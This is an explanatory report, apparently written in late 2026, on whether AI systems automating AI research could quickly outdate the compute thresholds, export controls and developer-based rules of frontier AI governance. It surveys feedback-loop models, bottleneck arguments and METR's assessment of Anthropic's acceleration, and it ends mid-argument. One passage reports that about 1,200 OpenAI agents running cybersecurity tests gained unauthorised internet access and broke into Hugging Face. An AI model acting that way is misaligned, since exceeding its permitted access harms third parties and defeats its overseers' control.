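# Whether AI-automated research would quickly change the features of AI that governance relies on

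## The features AI rules rely on, and the argument that they would not last

AI governance consists of the laws, regulations, treaties and voluntary commitments through which governments and companies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A growing part of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds models at or near that level.

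Legislators who write rules for these models care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, but both are hard to measure, especially before the model exists. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Legislators often respond by attaching legal duties to something that officials can observe now and that tends to go along with capability or harm, such as the amount of computation used for a model or the size of the company that made it. A governance anchor is a feature of AI development that a rule relies on in this way and treats as stable.

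The computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a figure of 350-million-fold growth over 13 years. A feature that changes this much can still be stable enough for a rule to rely on, if it changes slowly or predictably enough for officials to revise the rule before it stops covering what they meant it to cover.

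The features AI rules rely on today took shape while people did nearly all AI research. But in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing AI research and engineering that people used to do, could change these features within months.

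### Physical compute and effective compute

Much of the dispute turns on the difference between how much computing a developer does and how much the developer gets out of it.

To train a model, a developer runs a huge number of simple arithmetic operations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to fit its data. Training compute is the count of those operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are sums on numbers with a decimal point). This is physical compute: real chips perform it, in a real building, on a real electricity bill. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Researchers raise it by finding better training methods, and when it doubles, the same capability needs half the FLOP. Effective compute combines the two:

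effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that, as of March 2025, physical compute in notable frontier training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, while the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute more than tenfold a year, with physical compute contributing the larger share. If that decline continued, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with roughly 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and about 1.1 × 10^25 the year after that. Forethought adds another threefold yearly gain from improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, but bases that figure on an informal estimate by Anthropic.

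Better chips make each operation cheaper but don't change how many operations a model needs. They therefore let more developers afford to exceed a legal limit set in FLOP, while better algorithms let developers reach the same capability without exceeding it. A regulator can't tell from a FLOP count alone how efficient the algorithms were.

### Four anchors and the rules built on them

The European Union's AI Act makes the most direct use of high training compute. *Article 51* classifies general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, and presumes a model has those capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model, then assess and mitigate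 the systemic risks. The threshold creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article also directs the Commission to amend the threshold when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make that necessary, so the drafters expected at least ordinary technical progress to make it outdated.

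In late 2026 the compute threshold still stands at 10^25. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, but none of the eleven changes listed in an unofficial guide to it, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, affects the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and the power to have a model withdrawn. In November 2025 the technology lobby group CCIA called the threshold "outdated" and wanted it raised, Euronews (2025) reported. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. These critics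 worry that the threshold will cover too many models as training runs grow, but rising algorithmic efficiency could also allow a capable model to fall below it.

The United States had a federal counterpart in Executive Order 14110, which imposed reporting duties above a compute threshold in October 2023. A new administration revoked it in January 2025. The revocation had little to do with the technology, so the pace of research does not explain every short-lived rule.

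California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, usually called SB 53, also relies on there being few frontier developers. According to National Law Review, the law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test makes sense if rich companies build the dangerous models, but it would miss a small laboratory that reached the same capability on little money. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* shows that the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions.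 The first recommendations are almost due, but the definitions will not change until somebody amends the statute.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dates from December 2025. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the California law and one from Illinois as enacted legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This kind of oversight suits a world with a handful of large developers, because each can employ people to write a safety framework and file incident reports, and a state office can plausibly read what they send. If there were hundreds of developers, some of them abroad or anonymous, officials would learn much less from the same paperwork.

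The clearest example of a rule that relies on the concentrated chip supply chain is the US restriction on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in October 2022 and extended a year later. The controls define restricted chips by performance and also cover the machines that make them, notably the Dutch company ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography systems. Ansari (April 2026) treats the controls as standing policy but points out that they include no way to check where a chip ends up after its sale or whether a restricted buyer rents equivalent computing through the cloud. Even well-enforced controls would achieve little if many countries could make such chips themselves.

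Finally, AI rules assume that risk arises mainly after public release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Legislators have relied on this assumption less than on the others. The Commission wants to be notified while a model is still in development, and California's SB 53 provides for assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use. But coverage of risks before release is still limited. In 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents running inside the company on cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that September that SB 53 had not covered the hack.

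### The case for building on them

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute as an anchor for governance. Its argument starts from how compute differs from the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, and once a copy is out it is very hard to stop others from using it. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. Sastry and colleagues call this property excludability.

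Compute is also detectable, since large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is quantifiable because a developer can count operations and report the total, whereas there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. A small number of companies dominate chip design, lithography and fabrication, and production responds slowly to demand. A government can therefore focus on relatively few companies and data centres if it wants to know who is building the most advanced systems or influence who can build them.

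These properties also support the other anchors. If frontier training takes enormous amounts of compute, it is so expensive that few organisations can afford it, which makes it practical to ask each developer for a safety framework. This link is a strength while it lasts, but it also means that a sharp fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability could weaken these anchors as well as the FLOP threshold.

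Two years after Sastry and colleagues, Ansari gives the same three properties as the rationale for regulating compute. Measurement is the weak point in practice. Compute can be counted, but for now developers do the counting, and according to Ansari, no independent technical system verifies the figures they report in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check these figures.

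### The argument that automation would move them

The opposing argument can accept nearly all of this as an account of the past. Its point is that the anchors moved at a manageable pace because human researchers set the pace. The pieces of the argument are scattered over several works, and in order they run as follows:

1. AI research automation makes AI research much faster.
2. The speed-up reaches the anchored features, such as the compute a given capability needs or the number of developers able to reach it.
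3. Those features then change faster than governments can revise the rules that depend on them.
4. Rules built on those features therefore fail, because they no longer cover the models, developers or risks that legislators wrote them for.

The first premise draws on a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do more of the research. Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, think the loop could compress years of advances into months or less, but they call the evidence preliminary. Specialists disagree about how likely that is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to high degrees of automation and the other an early plateau. Participants broadly agreed that an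 extreme acceleration was possible. Toner and colleagues also warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

The second premise combines several claims, one for each anchor, and some could be true while others are false. Better software directly raises algorithmic efficiency, so it immediately changes what developers can do with 10^25 FLOP. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware typically has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Someone could therefore consistently believe that automation would make the European threshold ineffective but leave export controls on chips much as they are.

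The third premise depends on relative speed. Forethought argues that accelerating technology in effect slows down everything that does not accelerate with it, including human deliberation and the fixed schedules of institutions. The EU's AI Act gives some idea of how fast rules are normally made. The Commission proposed it in 2021, the final text appeared in July 2024, and enforcement of the rules for the most advanced models began in August 2026. Technical standards have moved even more slowly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. California's yearly review is fast by comparison, but if research ran at ten times its old pace, each year between reviews would bring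 what used to be a decade of progress.

How badly the rules would then fail depends on how legislators wrote them. A numerical limit with no exceptions would not cover a dangerous model trained just below it. The European presumption should fail less badly, because the Commission can still classify such a model by decision if it learns of the model in time and has the staff to assess it.

Critics of the argument make four main replies:

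- The loop is bottlenecked: research may run short of computing power for experiments, of data or of easy discoveries, so the large speed-up in the first premise may never arrive.
- Physical anchors hold, because even very good software cannot put up a chip factory or a data centre in a few weeks.
- Faster research is not faster risk, since turning a new capability into harm or benefit outside the laboratory often takes experiments, materials and people who adopt it.
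- Governance can speed up too, if officials use AI in their own work and settle in advance what they will do when the pace changes.

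## How automated research could speed itself up, and what could hold it back

Whether bottlenecks would stop the loop depends on how strongly one round of it feeds the next. On the account that Chan and colleagues give, one round runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer trains a model that can do part of the work of AI research, such as writing code or running experiments.
2. The developer runs many copies of the model on chips it already has.
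3. The copies find software improvements, for example better training methods, cleaner data or code that needs fewer operations.
4. With those improvements, the developer runs more copies on the same chips or trains a more capable model, and the next round begins.

These steps don't require new chips. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, while hardware stays roughly fixed. Older technologies also had feedback loops. For example, engineers design new chips on computers built from old ones. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the research, so that each improvement speeds up more of the next round.

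The second step could make the research workforce very large. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing than today's, but they might need much more. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the first such systems may need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies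 would then do the work of a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

More researchers speed up progress, but each new idea tends to be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these two effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. Progress then slows even though the workforce keeps growing, because two researchers need three months to write the six papers and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18.

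Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and four researchers finish the next 4.5 papers in just over a month. If this pattern continued, each doubling would take less time than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Because the workforce doubles each time, doublings speed up if the work needed for each one grows by less than a factor of two and slow down if it grows by more.

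Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the equation that most recent models start from, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

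While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L is the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which researchers run on it, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, this rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β.

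Researchers report this condition in two ways. Ord uses the exponent 1+λ−β, while most other researchers use the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The two are easy to confuse because both are called r in the literature and both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Their values can differ, however. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, Ord's exponent is 1.2 and the returns to research effort are 1.5.

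Those two values can also serve as an illustration, though nobody has measured them. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the second takes about three and a half and the third about three. After about 28 months and 17 doublings, efficiency is about 130,000 times its starting level, and the next doubling takes about 12 days. Shortly before month 31, efficiency in this model becomes infinite. If λ and β swap values, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and efficiency doubles only about five times in the first 28 months.

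Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects efficiency to become infinite. He takes a vertical asymptote as a sign that some factor missing from the equation must take over before then. He notes that the equation describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so it models a labour explosion. AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, which would add to the effect.

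Progress could be fast even with returns below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example with returns of 0.7, where the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would still become about 30 times better in under a year. They compare that, very roughly, with what the leading developers now gain in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

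### What the estimates imply

The most cited estimates of the returns to research effort come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper's central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes a fizzle (a value below 1). Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

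Chan and colleagues average the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, then ask how long it would take for AI progress to become ten times as fast. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace has risen more than tenfold, and progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

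The 17 months begin when AI can do all AI research, which has not happened yet. The calculation also assumes that compute and data never run short, that returns stay the same throughout, and that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, and Ord treats 1 as the maximum. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same ratio of λ to β delays the tenfold pace to about 23 months, which would make little difference to a legislature that takes three years to pass a law. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that such a jump could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months.

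A more serious problem is that all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have been possible only because they had more chips each year. Eth and Davidson put the returns at about 1 to 4 before accounting for this, and at about 0.5 to 2 after. There are also reasons to think the returns are higher, such as the fact that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. The adjusted range still runs from half the critical value of 1 to twice it, so a government can't use it to decide which outcome to plan for.

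Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether AI systems, even without fully automating research, are already useful enough that progress would accelerate if developers added no more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks and puts Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 one point apart. They calculate that each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points, and the company's engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point, below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

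So on this estimate the loop does not yet sustain itself, although the gain per point appears to be rising. The 15% figure depends on assuming that returns to research effort are exactly 1. With returns of 1.5, which is inside Ho and Whitfill's range, the same formula gives only about 10%. The comparison is rough because Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of research effort, while Ho and Whitfill count only people. Still, it shows that a small change in the assumed returns would be enough to change the answer. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote in a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Ord adds that measurements over a short period can't settle the question either way, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels that AI has not reached.

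### Experiments need chips

Automated researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Many of them could work with a fixed stock of chips if careful thought can replace experiments, but if every idea needs its own large training run, the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is closer to the truth. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 company-years), they looked at how the mix of research compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether λ exceeds β, as before. If it is below 1, the supply of compute caps research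 effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ in two ways. When they counted raw compute, σ was 2.58, well above 1. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether AI research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models.

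Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate for the same company and year in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but a ratio that changed over the years could badly distort the second result. The first result is also fragile, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

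The main disagreement is over how small an experiment can be and still be informative. Eth and Davidson answer the objection that compute would be a bottleneck by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that neither point removes the bottleneck if experiments have to keep matching the largest models. Better algorithms make those models more powerful too, so the experiments have to match a more powerful model. And a fixed ability to extrapolate from small runs raises the number of useful experiments only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

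Some improvements also bring large gains only when there is a lot of training compute. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings relatively small gains with less compute. If most algorithmic progress is like this, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of improvements it could use.

A compute bottleneck can still leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works out one case using a formula in which compute and researchers are mild complements (a σ of about 0.83). In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Sceptics can fairly say that this ceiling rules out a runaway explosion, but developers who reached it would make a month's progress every day, which is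 far too fast for a threshold that officials review once a year.

### Work that stays slow

Compute is one example of a more general problem, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job becomes S times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the formula to science. Making 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.65 times as fast, because the other 60% takes as long as before. Even if S is infinite, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1−f). To make AI research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work, and to make it a hundred times as fast, at least 99%.

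This is a strong argument against expecting an explosion from partial automation. It is weaker for the long run because f could change, as developers would have good reason to automate whatever tasks were holding research up. According to Chan and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and two co-authors, July 2026) models research on both software and hardware, and finds that automation could in principle lead to an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both. The speed required depends on which tasks stay hard to automate, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody has good data on that.

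Uneven automation could also make progress look faster at first than it turns out to be. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one. If the two cost the same at the start, AI can at most halve the total cost. They expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height and can't reach the rest. Under that analogy, according to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, after which the returns fell sharply.

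Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this limit by letting models attempt problems with checkable answers and learn from their successes. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training procedure and measure whether training takes less compute. It is poorly suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it possible that AI systems will rapidly become better at improving algorithms while their other abilities improve much more slowly.

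### Too many researchers, and waiting for the next model

In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are ten or ten million. Trammell (2026) calls this assumption implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

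How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the rest of technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. Copies of one AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. But they also tend to share blind spots, so a million copies may pursue fewer distinct ideas than a million people would. Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves, so for now this is mainly a reason to distrust the timing in simpler models.

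Many discoveries help only once a developer has trained a new model with them, and a frontier training run can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. The growth equation leaves out this delay. It treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the AI researchers slightly better. Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the loop the "generation time", and shows that it determines whether growth can ever become vertical.

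He argues that if every generation takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain stays finite however quickly the gains grow. A vertical asymptote requires generations to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. For example, generations lasting one month, then half a month, then a quarter, and so on, would all fit into two months. Shortening more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of a month and so on, would not be enough, because the total time would have no limit and growth would never become vertical.

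In the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, AI becomes about 31,000 times as efficient after 27 months under the continuous equation. Ord's step-by-step version, with a fixed generation time of three months, gives about 130 times, and by then efficiency is doubling about every two and a half months. The figure rises to just under 500 if researchers can build on each other's findings while they wait for the next model. Steady four-month doublings would have given about 110. A fixed training time could therefore remove most of the feedback loop's effect over those 27 months, although growth would keep accelerating afterwards.

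Developers would try to shorten the wait. Eth and Davidson suggest that if training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut its runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Developers can also improve a model without retraining it, for example by rewriting the software that lets it use tools. Ord agrees that some of these cycles of improvement take only seconds, but he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while the time between model generations shrank, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off. Estimates of how much progress is possible before it levels off are close to guesswork. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes 6 to 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency,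 equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

Ord's result makes the most extreme scenarios less likely, but he warns against taking much comfort from it. A steady tenfold pace, with no further acceleration, would be enough to make a compute threshold outdated. A need for experiments close to the size of the largest models is the constraint most likely to prevent even this, but the evidence on whether such experiments are needed is evenly split.

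### Three loops with different time lags

So far we have assumed that the number of chips stays fixed, but AI could also help with hardware, through two further loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip-production loop, they help to build and run more factories and data centres, which increases the number of chips.

Hardware research has paid off at least as well as software research, and perhaps better. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5 for the returns to research on graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, between 2006 and 2022, though they think it may be somewhat too high. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven by chips alone. If AI researchers needed two years to double computing speed, the faster chips would let them double it again in one year, then in six months,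 and so on, until the speed became infinite after four years. The weakness is again generation time, because new kinds of chips can't be made as quickly as the later doublings would require.

The loops differ most in how long one round takes. A round of the software loop can take anywhere from seconds, for a change to the tools around a model, to months, for a new training run. In the chip-technology loop, a better design can't be used for training until a factory has produced it in quantity, which causes the lag of years that Chan and colleagues describe. Ord gives a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography as an example of a loop that takes decades. The chip-production loop requires land, power, machinery and permission to build. Robots might eventually speed up the construction, but they would not resolve local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre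 projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

A single company can shorten the wait by spending more. A developer whose models improve can earn more and buy more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate feedback loop. But until factories produce more chips, much of what one developer gains this way comes at the expense of other buyers.

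Each loop therefore threatens different features that governance relies on. The software loop could make compute thresholds outdated within months. It also weakens the assumption that risk arises mainly after release, because a developer would use each improved system for its own research before releasing it. It might also change the number of frontier developers, but the direction is less clear, because cheaper training helps newcomers while automated research favours whoever already has the best models.

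The chip-technology loop would bring more developers above a threshold by making compute cheaper, and it would gradually make the performance limits in export controls outdated. Both effects would probably take years. Scarce chips and a concentrated supply chain are the most secure of the anchors, because other countries would need their own factories and machines before they could stop relying on current suppliers. Better software can reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given capability, but only the two hardware loops can change who can make the chips.

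## How much faster AI research has become so far

Until recently, outsiders could study the feedback loop only through theory, historical data and what AI companies chose to publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave METR a much closer look at its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result.

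### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined workload of about two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models.

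The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite benchmark score on which Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access to it.

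Scores from public models alone could still reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, with no change in the underlying pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that the newer, unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. A LessWrong forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. If so, part of the 1.9 is a one-time gain.

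The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. For example, the index depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

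If the pace were only 1.1 times what it was before, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Most of the METR team nevertheless estimated that it had about doubled, though they said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They also relied on other evidence, much of which is not public.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers accelerate. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder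 to check.

Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself puts it. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for instance, METR said it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who saw all of it might still arrive at a different figure.

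### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but this estimate is subjective and has substantial uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Anthropic staff disagreed about what caused the acceleration. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because writing the code for each could take a day or more, and that AI now lets them test far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

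The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI can hardly have caused this by taking over the research, since Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code until early 2025, according to the company's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A single good idea about training can evidently speed up progress by as much as METR now attributes to automation, which is a reason to treat the 80% with care. The recent doubling also started from a pace that was already high, since nearly all of METR's comparison period falls after April 2024.

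METR found that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration comes mainly from people using AI. The growth equation that Ord and others use describes a later stage, in which AI does all the research.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The inference has three steps:

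1. Capabilities improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better software. If compute isn't growing any faster, better software has to account for the whole doubling. Since software is only one of the two sources, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then uses 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
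2. Finding better software takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour. To get two to three times the output from the same compute, a developer then needs four to nine times the labour.
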